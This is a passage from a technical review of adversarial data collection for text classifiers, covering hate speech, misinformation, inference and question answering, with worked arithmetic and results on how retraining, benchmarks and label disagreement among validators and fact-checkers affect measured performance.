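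Suppose there are two labels, 5% of texts are labelled at random (δ), and the classifier makes avoidable errors on at most 1% of all texts (ε). Any classifier will get about half of the randomly labelled texts wrong, which is 2.5% of all texts. So at least 2.5 of every 3.5 errors, or 71%, come from randomly labelled texts, although these are only 5% of the content. Shirali and colleagues prove that when δ is larger than ε, such texts can keep making up a substantial share of the training data for a number of rounds that grows with δ/ε. Training then puts less weight on getting the clear cases right.

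Validators can remove many texts that only appear to fool a classifier. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, they rejected about half of the apparent failures. Validators help less when people have good reasons to label a text differently. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that their contractors tended to write borderline descriptions of injuries, especially against the retrained classifiers. When the researchers attacked the same classifiers with the same tool but different strategies, they found clear-cut failures. The contractors' texts had therefore missed some of the classifiers' weaknesses.

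### Does retraining remove them?

Retraining usually makes the next attack harder, though it can leave some weaknesses in place and introduce others. Ziegler and colleagues found that passages which fooled their final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start. In Adversarial NLI, by contrast, the new texts introduced new cues.

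Whether repeating the process keeps helping is less clear. The hate speech detectors improved a lot after one or two rounds and very little after that. Shirali and colleagues' theory offers one possible reason. Its simplest version assumes that all labels are correct and a perfect classifier exists. Developers train a classifier, collect its errors, mix them in equal parts with the starting data, and train another. Each later round adds the newest classifier's errors, again in equal parts. All the classifiers then decide the final answer by majority vote. If the starting data resemble the target content, three rounds reduce the error from the order of ε to the order of ε².

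Suppose ε is 1% and the starting data match the target content exactly. A majority vote of three classifiers is wrong only when at least two of them misclassify the same text.

- The first classifier is wrong on at most 1% of texts.
- Those errors make up half of the second training set. The second classifier is wrong on at most 1% of that whole set, so it can be wrong on at most 2% of the first one's errors.
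- The two are therefore wrong together on at most 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%, of the content.

The same reasoning gives 0.03% for the first and third classifiers and 0.06% for the second and third. The vote is wrong on at most the sum of the three figures, 0.11%, which is 11ε².

More rounds do not guarantee further progress. Each new set of errors reduces the weight of the earlier ones, so a later classifier can repeat an old mistake and still keep its overall error within ε. Shirali and colleagues prove that, however many rounds developers run, there are cases in which the vote's error never falls below ε²/8. A more elaborate design reduces the error to the order of ε³, but it takes nine rounds, arranged in three linked sequences of three.

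This is a worst-case result, so it does not predict that a particular project will stall after round three. To see how often stalling happens, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on two existing datasets, one of images and one of inference problems, by giving more weight to the examples a model got wrong. No people wrote new examples. The average error levelled off above zero in both datasets, although a classifier with no errors existed. The guarantee for three rounds also depends on keeping every classifier and combining their predictions by vote, whereas the hate speech projects replaced each detector with the next.

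### How a repaired detector can do worse

Accuracy on ordinary content can fall even if writers find real weaknesses and retraining removes them. Suppose 95% of a platform's posts are common kinds and 5% are rare kinds that the detector handles badly. Writers concentrate on the rare kinds, and the developers retrain the detector.

| Texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Common kinds | 90% | 86% |
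| Rare kinds | 30% | 70% |
| Ordinary content (5% rare) | 87% | 85.2% |
| Adversarial test (80% rare) | 42% | 73.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary content falls from 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30 = 87% to 0.95 × 86 + 0.05 × 70 = 85.2%, even though the same change makes accuracy on the adversarial test much higher.

Losing a superficial cue such as alarmist tone could cause a drop in performance like the one on common posts, if the cue had been helping the detector there.

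Retraining gains 40 points of accuracy on the rare kinds and loses four on the rest, so it improves overall accuracy only if the rare kinds make up more than about 9% of the content. People who want to spread false claims can push the share past that point by copying whatever gets through. A platform might also accept lower overall accuracy if the rare posts do more damage. In either case, it needs to know how much accuracy it loses on everything else.

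### A randomized comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, measured this trade-off in models that read a short passage and mark the words that answer a question. The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or questions with no model to fool. All three groups used the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions per passage. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions, at a cost of about $50,000.

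Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of 11,330 questions each from the passages on which BERT had failed at least once. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions people had written to fool it, whether or not they succeeded. The third contained questions written without a model. Comparing the first two sets separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding.

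Adversarial training usually helped on adversarial tests from an earlier project. On three such tests, RoBERTa found the exact answer 21.9%, 30.2% and 46.3% of the time when trained on the fooling questions, compared with 12.8%, 20.0% and 40.0% when trained on the standard questions.

On 12 outside datasets, models mostly did better after training on the standard questions than on the adversarial ones. BERT scored higher on all 12, and Kaushik and colleagues report that the advantage was statistically significant on nine. The table shows the average percentage of exact answers across the 12 datasets. In the last column, RoBERTa also trained on 23,100 existing questions.

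| New training questions | BERT, new questions only | RoBERTa, new questions only | RoBERTa, new and existing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.6 |
| Fooled BERT | 23.4 | 38.0 | 42.2 |
| Written to fool BERT, random sample | 30.2 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Written without a model | 33.2 | 43.9 | 47.7 |

Most of the drop in performance came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. With the random sample, adversarial collection was three points behind standard collection for BERT and about one point behind for RoBERTa. Adding only fooling questions to the existing data made RoBERTa perform worse than adding nothing. Failed attempts are therefore worth keeping for training, and Nie and colleagues kept them in Adversarial NLI.

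The content of the questions helps to explain this. Of the 1,130 questions in each development set, 148 began with "when" in the standard set, 103 in the random adversarial sample and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. The counts for "who" were 220, 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so writers who wanted the bonus had a reason to avoid them. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore saw fewer "when" and "who" questions, which people often ask.

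Label errors may also have contributed. Validators checked only about a fifth of the questions, and the bonus depended only on the model's answer, so wrong answer keys were probably more common among the questions that "fooled" BERT. The table may therefore overstate the harm of training on genuine failures.

One of the 12 datasets, DROP, was an exception for RoBERTa, which scored 38.1% on it after training on the random adversarial sample and 24.4% after training on standard questions. DROP was also collected adversarially, and its questions often require arithmetic. Of 100 questions from the random adversarial sample, 18 required arithmetic, compared with seven of 100 standard questions. Adversarial training helped most when the test questions resembled those the writers had produced.

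### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik and colleagues had writers attack a fixed model and did not retrain it for another round. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that the benefits of adversarial training would take many rounds to appear. To make 20 rounds feasible, they used only ten paragraphs, taken from old books on subjects such as yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Crowdworkers wrote statements about each paragraph, and the model predicted whether the paragraph showed each statement to be true.

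Separate groups of writers worked with no model, against a fixed model, or against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and other workers checked every label. For the test, the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 new statements about the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model. They dropped 21 that crowdworkers often labelled differently.

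Standard collection was ahead for the first four rounds, then its results levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained target reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the standard model. The model trained on data written against the fixed target scored in between. People averaged 93.2%. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as a standard one, but more standard data would probably not have closed the gap, since its results had levelled off.

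Part of the advantage was specific to the type of model. Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the same datasets. It scored 83.1% with standard data and 85.8% with data collected against the retrained target, which is 16% fewer errors.

The adversarial statements were also more varied. They averaged 12.1 words instead of 10.1, contained more distinct word pairs (25,600 against 23,300) and resembled one another less. They also seem to have contained fewer superficial cues. A model that saw only the statements, without the paragraphs, labelled 69.7% of the adversarial ones correctly and 75.4% of the standard ones. Some of that gap may come from the balance of labels, because always choosing the more common label would be right about 54.6% of the time on the adversarial data and 58.5% on the standard data. Retraining the target did not reduce the cues further, since a model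 that saw only the statements labelled 69.3% correctly when they were written against the fixed target.

The main limit of the result is that training and testing used the same ten paragraphs, with about 700 training statements for each. When Wallace and colleagues tested the final models on two outside inference datasets, the models from all three groups performed about as well as each other and the model they had started from. Twenty rounds had improved the model's performance on those ten paragraphs but had not noticeably changed it elsewhere.

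So the two studies are compatible. Many rounds of adversarial collection can produce better training data than standard collection when the subject is narrow and writers cover it densely. Neither study found a general advantage on material from other sources.

### Evidence from detectors on ordinary posts

Testing a hate speech detector on ordinary content is laborious because so little of it is hateful. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, and had three people label each one. On average 0.7% were hateful, and in English only 0.4%.

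They scored detectors by average precision. Each detector ranks the texts from most to least hateful, and its score is higher the nearer the hateful ones are to the top. A random ranking of the English tweets would score about 0.4%. The detectors below include the one from Vidgen and colleagues' four rounds and the one from Goldzycher and colleagues' German project.

| Detector | Language | HateCheck | Random tweets |
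|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues' | English | 98.7% | 4.2% (± 2.2) |
| Trained on tweets | English | 82.2% | 9.0% (± 3.9) |
| Perspective | English | 95.1% | 10.1% (± 3.5) |
| Goldzycher and colleagues' | German | 97.2% | 19.3% (± 5.0) |
| Perspective | German | 96.0% | 18.8% (± 4.4) |

Vidgen and colleagues' detector had the best HateCheck score of the six English detectors but came fourth on the random tweets. That sample contained only about 80 hateful tweets, so the margins of error are wide. But on a separate sample of American tweets, their detector scored 3.1% (± 0.9) and the tweet-trained detector scored 8.2% (± 2.7), a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

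This does not show that adversarial collection caused the poor result. The other detector had the advantage of being trained on tweets. Tonneau and colleagues also counted attacks on political groups as hateful. These attacks were common in the English sample and may not fit the definition that Vidgen and colleagues' writers used. The German detector, also trained on adversarially collected data, did as well as any on German tweets. Its training data included newspaper sentences and translations as well as free writing, and that variety may have helped.

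False alarms are an especially serious problem when hateful content is this rare. Among 10,000 English tweets, about 40 are hateful and 9,960 are not. If retraining raises the false alarm rate by one percentage point, the detector wrongly flags about 100 more tweets, two and a half times the number of hateful ones. This problem is hard to see in a test set where half the texts are hateful.

Some studies measured a detector's performance before and after retraining. Dinan and colleagues' detector lost about five points of F1 on Wikipedia comments after three rounds of training on adversarial data, but only about one point after training on the same amount of standard data.

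Ziegler and colleagues' classifier had no such loss on ordinary story passages, and its false alarm rate fell slightly, from 25.5% to 24.5%. Adversarial examples made up only about 11% of its training data, and many of them described no injury, whereas Dinan and colleagues' writers had supplied only offensive messages. The proportion of adversarial text and the balance of its labels could therefore explain much of the difference in results, although the two projects also differed in task and model. The story passages came from the same source as the original training data, so they were an easier test than text from a new platform would be.

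### What carries over to misinformation

No published study seems to have tested a misinformation detector on a random sample of ordinary posts before and after training it on adversarial texts written by people. Any answer has to be inferred from the experiments above, and some parts of them apply to misinformation detection better than others.

Both the arithmetic and the effect of the bonus apply to any classifier. Writers paid to fool a misinformation detector have little reason to write the falsehoods it already catches. If those are the common ones, such as familiar rumours about vaccines, training only on the attempts that fooled the detector could make it worse at catching them. Adding the failed attempts and ordinary posts to the training data should limit this.

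Wallace and colleagues' result is most relevant to evidence-based detectors, because their starting model was trained partly on a version of FEVER. It gives some reason to expect that many rounds would help with a stable set of claims and documents, such as recurring claims about one disease. There is much less reason to expect better performance on future news, which is more like the outside datasets on which their models did not improve. The comparison with content-only detectors is weaker still, because the inference model was given a text that settled the answer.

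Adversarial training also has more to offer in misinformation detection than in question answering. Nobody was trying to defeat Kaushik and colleagues' models on the 12 outside datasets, whereas people who spread false claims change their wording to avoid detection. Testing on a fixed sample of last month's posts would not show the benefit of preparing for those changes. The value of adversarial training therefore depends on how many people adapt their wording this way and whether they find the same weaknesses as the paid writers, and none of these studies measured either.

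A direct test would train two copies of a detector, one on adversarial data and the other on standard data that cost the same, and compare them on random posts collected afterwards. The sample would need to be large, because if 1% of posts were false, 20,000 posts would contain only about 200 false ones. Many of these posts would also need a fact-check, whereas Tonneau and colleagues' annotators could usually label a tweet by reading it.

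## What a test written against one model can show

Besides training a detector on adversarial texts, developers might use them as a test to compare detectors or to estimate how safe one detector is. Both uses are risky because the texts are a sample of what particular people tried against one particular model.

### Selection against the target

Suppose models A and B each misclassify 100 of the same 1,000 texts, including 40 that both misclassify. Each model is 90% accurate. If a team builds a test from A's 100 failures, A scores 0% by construction. B fails only on the 40 shared texts, so it scores 60%. A test built from B's failures would reverse the result.

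Such a test can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a third model misclassifies 150 of the 1,000 texts, including only 30 of A's failures. It is 85% accurate overall, but it scores 70% on the test, ten points higher than B.

The randomized study by Kaushik and colleagues contains a real case. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on the same 23,100 existing questions, and the three found the exact answer to 73.3%, 73.5% and 74.2% of similar held-out questions. On questions that had fooled BERT, BERT scored 0.0%, RoBERTa 7.3% and ELECTRA 7.5%. A RoBERTa model trained on about half as many questions was worse than BERT on the ordinary questions, at 70.6%, but still beat it on the fooling ones, at 4.5%. (Several other scores in the same table are identical for BERT and ELECTRA, which looks like a copying error, so RoBERTa's figures are the safer ones.)

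The gap is much smaller than in the invented case because RoBERTa also failed on about 93% of the questions that fooled BERT. This supports the method because it suggests that the writers mostly found questions that are hard for more than one model. But some of the overlap arose because RoBERTa struggled with the workers' questions generally. It correctly answered only 32.7% of those written without any model. Wrong answer keys, which were probably more common among the fooling questions, would also add to the overlap because they lower every model's score.

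### The case against adversarial benchmarks

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that finding examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. They worry that this practice encourages researchers to build models that are "different without being better". A new model can top the rankings either by making fewer errors than the target model or by making different errors, which the test has no examples to expose. A team could aim for different errors, for instance by avoiding all the text on which the target was trained, so that the two models do not share the same quirks.

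They also object that the method removes whatever the target already does well. Questions that test an essential skill can disappear, as many of the "when" questions did from Kaushik and colleagues' data. A later model could then lose that skill without scoring lower on the test.

Bowman and Dahl would rather repair conventional tests by giving them broader coverage, more reliable labels and enough examples to detect small differences. Telling 80% accuracy from 81% takes a few thousand examples, but telling 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that half a million examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Adversarial tests avoid much of this cost by leaving out the easy examples, but leaving them out also causes these tests' problems.

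In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how the target model affects the resulting test. They mostly studied filtering, which selects hard examples from an existing dataset. They trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the texts, then dropped the examples these classifiers usually got right. They repeated this with 18 models on four datasets.

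Filtering with stronger models made the test harder for all 18 models tested. Most scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of MNLI, a standard inference dataset, but none exceeded 45% after it was filtered with the strongest model. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Some of this was noise, since a few answers can change the order when scores are close. But there was also a consistent bias against models that shared a pretrained base with the filter, which almost always fell in the ranking and never rose.

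The filtered tests also contained more disputed examples. On the two datasets with five labels per example, annotators agreed with each other less as the filtering model got stronger. The models' ranking therefore depended heavily on the examples with the least certain labels.

Phang and colleagues had less evidence on tests written by people. On rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, most models performed at about chance. Only the largest models of a newer type, DeBERTa, did better, while RoBERTa, the target in both rounds, scored clearly below chance. A model that merely found the texts difficult would score near chance, so a score well below it is a sign that the texts were selected because the model got them wrong. Phang and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions from this, because only two of their 18 models were targets of the written tests they studied. They recommend testing a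 wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the target's own score.

### Using several target models

Kiela and colleagues accept that the data may depend too heavily on the target model. They propose having writers work against several models with different designs, and the fourth NLI round on Dynabench used two. They did not consider the problem urgent, because results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically between models.

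Using several target models makes the comparison fairer among them, but not for other models. In the invented example, the combined failures of A and B come to 160 texts. Each model fails on 100 of them, so both score 37.5%. Suppose an outside model also misclassifies 100 of the original 1,000 texts, sharing 40 failures with A and 40 with B, including 20 on which all three fail. It fails on 60 of the 160 test texts and so scores 62.5%, although it is no more accurate than A or B on the original texts.

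Kiela and colleagues concede that their method can't account for models that do not exist yet ("Obviously, we can't"). They expect a varied group of good models to be a reasonable stand-in for future ones, but they don't guarantee it. Scores also change meaning from round to round, and they point out that machine translation researchers already use a new test each year and don't compare results across years. When they test a model on all the rounds, they might give recent rounds more weight, and they would add good fixed tests.

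Bowman and Dahl suggest another way to use adversarial writing, without selecting texts against a single system. Writers would attack each of several systems in a periodic competition, run alongside an ordinary test, and the organisers would compare how hard it was to find valid failures in each. The result would still depend on what the writers thought to try.

### Why a low fooling rate is weak evidence of safety

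Suppose a developer draws 300 posts at random from a platform and the detector labels all of them correctly. If its error rate were 1%, it would mislabel at least one post in a sample of that size about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), so the true rate is probably lower. The same calculation doesn't work for 300 failed attempts by writers to fool the detector, because their texts are not a random sample and a writer's successive attempts are usually similar.

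Writers also tend to repeat what works, especially when each success earns a bonus. Suppose a detector has 50 separate weaknesses and the writers know how to exploit only five. If retraining removes those five, the fooling rate drops almost to zero while 45 weaknesses remain. Something similar happened in hate speech detection, where the error rate fell over four rounds and then rose sharply when the writers had to use emoji.

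A small group is also likely to share a language and a background. All 17 players of the COVID-19 game were Slovaks who knew something about IT. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) shows how much local language can matter in hate speech detection. On a random sample of about 30,000 Nigerian tweets, a detector fine-tuned on American posts had an average precision of 0.6%, while the best detector fine-tuned on the team's own Nigerian data reached 34%. One tweet the team labelled hateful uses "ashawo", a word for a prostitute that writers in London or New York would probably never try.

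More data from the same kinds of people may not help much. In their later study of 12 languages and countries, Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups that research datasets cover with the groups that people attacked on Twitter. Detectors did better where the two matched more closely (correlation 0.76), while the amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with performance. Twelve cases can't establish a cause, and most of those datasets were not adversarial, but the result suggests that developers should recruit writers who know about different targets and dialects before paying their existing writers for more texts.

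### Precision depends on prevalence

A detector's precision, the share of flagged posts that really are harmful, depends partly on prevalence, the share of all posts that are harmful:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here r is the share of harmful posts the detector catches, f is the share of other posts it wrongly flags, and π is the prevalence. The table shows what a detector would do with 10,000 posts if it caught 95% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 7% of the rest, roughly the rates that Vidgen and colleagues' final detector achieved on HateCheck.

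| Prevalence | Hateful posts | Hateful posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 5,400 | 5,130 | 322 | 94% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 693 | 12% |
| 0.16% | 16 | 15 | 699 | 2% |

About 54% of the texts in Vidgen and colleagues' four rounds were hateful, compared with 0.16% of the random Nigerian tweets. The detector's error rates are the same in every row of the table. To regain a precision of 94% at a prevalence of 1%, it would have to flag only about 0.06% of harmless posts, down from 7%.

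The calculation assumes that the two error rates stay the same on ordinary posts, and they probably don't. Adversarial writers and test designers choose harmless texts that look hateful, while most harmless posts are about everyday topics such as football or lunch. The false alarm rate on ordinary posts should therefore be lower than 7%. Ordinary hateful posts may also be easier or harder to catch than the ones in the test.

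Measurements on random tweets suggest that precision is still poor. For each language and country in the later Twitter study, Tonneau and colleagues took the detector with the best average precision. None of these detectors had a threshold at which its precision and the share of hate it caught both exceeded 50%. Many of the false positives were rude posts that attacked no group, which made up 32.3% of the 50 tweets each detector rated most hateful, averaged across the samples.

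Low precision matters less if people review the flagged posts, but the workload is large. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets would mean reviewing at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5.1 million English ones a day. The same calculation applies to false claims, which usually take longer to check. A fooling rate does not measure this workload, because the organisers set the proportion of harmful texts in the collection.

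### Rating examples by how people and models fare

A test can depend less on its target if researchers rate each example by the results of many models, and of people too. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a score of this kind, AdvScore. It builds on item response theory, a method from exam design that uses a record of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. The probability that person or model i answers question j correctly is

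$$p_{ij}=\sigma\big(\gamma_j(\beta_i-\theta_j)\big)$$

where β is ability, θ is difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The remaining term, γ, describes how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. It should be close to zero for an ambiguous question such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", where the answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi and ability makes little difference.

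The score for a question is then

$$\mathrm{AdvScore}_j=\frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j)$$

The margin, μ, is a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's, where "skilled" means above average for the group. The penalty, δ, grows when the most able people differ in their chances of success, which Sung and colleagues treat as a sign of a badly posed question. The bonus, κ, is larger for questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones. When γ is positive, their definition simplifies to κ = 1 − e^(−γ). A positive score means that people do better than models.

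They calculated the score for four datasets, using ten models released between 2020 and 2024.

| Dataset | Margin (μ) | Bonus (κ) | Penalty (δ) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA, their own trivia questions | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe, earlier trivia questions | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FoolMeTwice, claims based on Wikipedia | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle, general knowledge questions | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

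For AdvQA, using the averages gives 0.17 ÷ 1.08 × 1.93 ≈ 0.30. The published value is 0.31 because it is the average of the scores for individual questions.

FoolMeTwice, the only fact-checking set of the four, has had a negative score since 2022. Sung and colleagues suggest that models have become better at fact-checking or have trained on similar questions. FoolMeTwice also has a low bonus, which means that its claims do little to separate strong test-takers from weak ones, perhaps because anyone guessing between "true" and "false" is right half the time.

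Selection against a target does not fully explain AdvQA's lead. Its writers worked against small question-answering models and two search systems, but the ten models that Sung and colleagues scored included only one of these, a search system. The comparison between datasets is less reliable because teams of trivia experts answered the AdvQA questions, while crowdworkers in Si and colleagues' study answered those in FoolMeTwice. Better players would widen the margin even if the questions were no harder for models.

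Sung and colleagues do not seem to have published a successor to AdvScore, but one member of that team also worked on *AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026), which applies item response theory to trivia questions about sound recordings. People answered 32% of the questions correctly, and the models averaged less than 9%. *AUDITA* also reports that some questions in older audio datasets were difficult but barely distinguished strong test-takers from weak ones, often because several sounds overlapped. A test made only of hard examples could easily fill up with such questions.

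Other researchers now rate the difficulty of examples using models alone. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimates the difficulty of each item in eight safety benchmarks from the responses of up to 192 models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) leaves out each of 12 models in turn to test whether such estimates depend on any one of them, and finds that the estimates remain stable. This is encouraging, but the benchmarks were mostly mathematics and coding problems that were not written to defeat any of the 12 models.

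Using models alone is cheaper, but it can't separate texts that only models find hard from texts that people also get wrong. AdvScore can separate them, but it needs answers from skilled people for every dataset. It also needs a correct answer key, because an error in the key would count against the people and models who answered correctly.

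## Who decides that a claim is false

Adversarial collection relies on a second person being able to identify the correct label when the model can't. If that person can't either, nobody can tell whether a text fooled the model or its writer chose the wrong label.

The assumption is safest when validators are judging what sentences mean. In Adversarial NLI, validators had the passage and the statement, and nothing else could change the answer. Validators of hate speech have to apply a definition and judge what a speaker meant, but most of the evidence is in the text. For misinformation, validators usually have to look the claim up, and the label then depends on what they find and how strictly they read it.

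### Label errors gather among the successes

Suppose writers submit 1,000 texts, 5% of them are mislabelled, and the model is 90% accurate against the true labels. With only two labels, the model appears to fail whenever it classifies a mislabelled text correctly, because its output differs from the recorded label.

| | 950 rightly labelled texts | 50 wrongly labelled texts |
|---|---|---|
| Model right about the truth | 855 count as correct | 45 only appear to fool the model |
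| Model wrong about the truth | 95 fool the model | 5 count as correct |

The project records 140 successes, the texts the developers most want, and 45 of them (32%) are label errors. The error rate across the whole collection is 5%.

The share of apparent successes that are label errors rises as the model improves. If the model is 98% accurate, 19 correctly labelled texts fool it and 49 mislabelled ones appear to, so label errors make up 72% of the apparent successes. With the original model and a label error rate of 1%, the share drops to 8%. The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on mislabelled texts and on the rest. It may do worse on mislabelled texts, since people tend to mislabel difficult ones, and that would lower the share. Paying writers for each apparent success would raise the share.

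Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, found a similar pattern in existing fact-checking data. They built an AI system that checks claims against documents it finds online, then re-examined the cases where it disagreed with a dataset's labels. This raised the system's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. More than 60% of its apparent errors therefore came from wrong labels, ambiguous claims or similar problems in the data. The new scores are probably slightly too high, because nobody re-examined the cases where the system and the label agreed. In the worked example, the same procedure would raise the measured accuracy from 86% to 90.5%, which is half a percentage point too high, because it would miss the five texts that the model and the label both got wrong.

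Labels from professionals have this problem too. For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had experts with fact-checking experience label claims from AI models' answers about the news, and trained an AI judge to apply the same standard. A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had labelled true but the judge had labelled false. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim had an identifiable flaw. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

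### How far people agree

Agreement between validators is a rough guide to how many labels are doubtful. A common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Alpha fell from 0.815 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4 among the people who validated Vidgen and colleagues' hate speech texts. Experts had to review 760 texts in round 2, 981 in round 3 and 967 in round 4.

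This disagreement was only partly about whether a text was hateful, because Vidgen and colleagues also counted validators as disagreeing if they flagged a text as unrealistic or disputed only the type or target of the hate. Still, the later rounds contained more implied abuse, which people often disagree about, so the writers were producing more texts that people found hard to judge as they got better at finding ones the model found hard.

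In FoolMeTwice, voters picked the wrong claim 20.4% of the time, even though they could ask for evidence. When they did, the label was usually still right. Eisenschlos and colleagues examined the 25 claims with the worst voting records and removed only three as incorrect. A second person's vote therefore helped to find suspect labels, but the passage the writer had marked was a better basis for deciding whether those labels were correct.

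Professional fact-checkers also often disagree about whether a claim is misinformation. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues gave three fact-checkers 207 articles that Facebook's systems had selected for checking. The fact-checkers researched each article and rated it true, misleading or false, or said they couldn't tell. All three agreed on 49.3% of the articles, and all three gave different ratings to 8.7%. Their agreement was 0.38 on kappa, a measure with the same reference points as alpha, and was lower for political news than for other news.

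Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, report a kappa of 0.42 for professionals who rated popular articles soon after publication. Wilde and colleagues' experts reached an alpha of only 0.39, even though they chose only between "true" and "false". Their written reasons suggest they mostly differed over how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether it covered "most" states.

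Published verdicts from fact-checking organisations are much more consistent. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found 749 claims checked by Snopes, an American fact-checking site, that matched claims checked by PolitiFact. The two gave the same rating to 69.6% of them. Lee and colleagues then read the other 228 cases and sorted them by the reason for the difference.

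| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes uses more categories | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different parts of the story | 59 |
| The claims differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim unproven and PolitiFact found it false | 13 |
| The conclusions contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction concerned a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took him to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact thought he could have meant any American.

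Other comparisons also find that organisations agree about clear cases and differ over degrees. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared verdicts on statements Donald Trump made as president. The *Washington Post* and PolitiFact almost always agreed that a statement was false or misleading, but agreed only moderately on how deceptive it was. The *Post*'s database left out true statements, so the comparison did not fully test whether the two agree on what is true and what is false. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found good agreement on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements rated "Half True" or "Mostly False".

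Published verdicts probably look more consistent because fact-checkers choose their claims. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites research showing that fact-checkers look for claims that are checkable, have available evidence and have spread widely. Fact-checkers in *Show Me the Work* (2025) also describe discussing their verdicts before publication. The professionals in Allen and colleagues' study instead rated whatever Facebook's systems had selected. In adversarial collection, the writers choose the claims and have a reason to make them hard to judge, so the lower agreement figures better indicate how often validators would agree.

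### Claims that resist a single label

Some claims change from false to true. The claim that a COVID-19 vaccine exists was false early in the pandemic and true by the end of 2020. If writers used it in an early round, the "false" label would stay in the training data for every later round unless someone corrected it.

In other cases only the evidence changes. On 9 April 2021, Snopes rated as "Unproven" the claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. PolitiFact rated it "False" three days later. Two validators, one working on each date, could have chosen different labels without either making a mistake.

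A true statement can also mislead. Suppose a vaccine cuts a disease's fatality rate from 10% to 2%, and 900 of a town's 1,000 older residents have had it. If all 1,000 catch the disease, 18 vaccinated and 10 unvaccinated residents die. A post saying that most of the dead were vaccinated is accurate, but readers may conclude that the vaccine doesn't work. A validator asked whether the post is false should answer no, but one asked whether it is misleading has to guess what readers will infer. Eisenschlos and colleagues kept to factual errors in FoolMeTwice and warn that models trained on it cannot detect misleading framing.

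Satire is harder still to label in a dataset that stores only text. Snopes gives it a separate rating because a satirist writes false sentences without asserting them. If someone copies a satirical article to another site and presents it as news, it becomes misinformation even though its words are the same. The right label depends on where the text appeared and how its publisher presented it.

For many claims, the evidence doesn't settle the matter. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts judged each of five medical claims against abstracts of research papers. In 20 of the 25 judgments, they found no relevant abstracts, and experts who had the same evidence still disagreed. If a project allows only "true" and "false", it has to choose a default for such claims. Wilde and colleagues told their experts to reserve "false" for claims that evidence clearly contradicted and to mark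 the rest "true". Another project could label unsupported claims "false", and the two datasets would then give opposite labels to the same text, even if everyone agreed about the facts.

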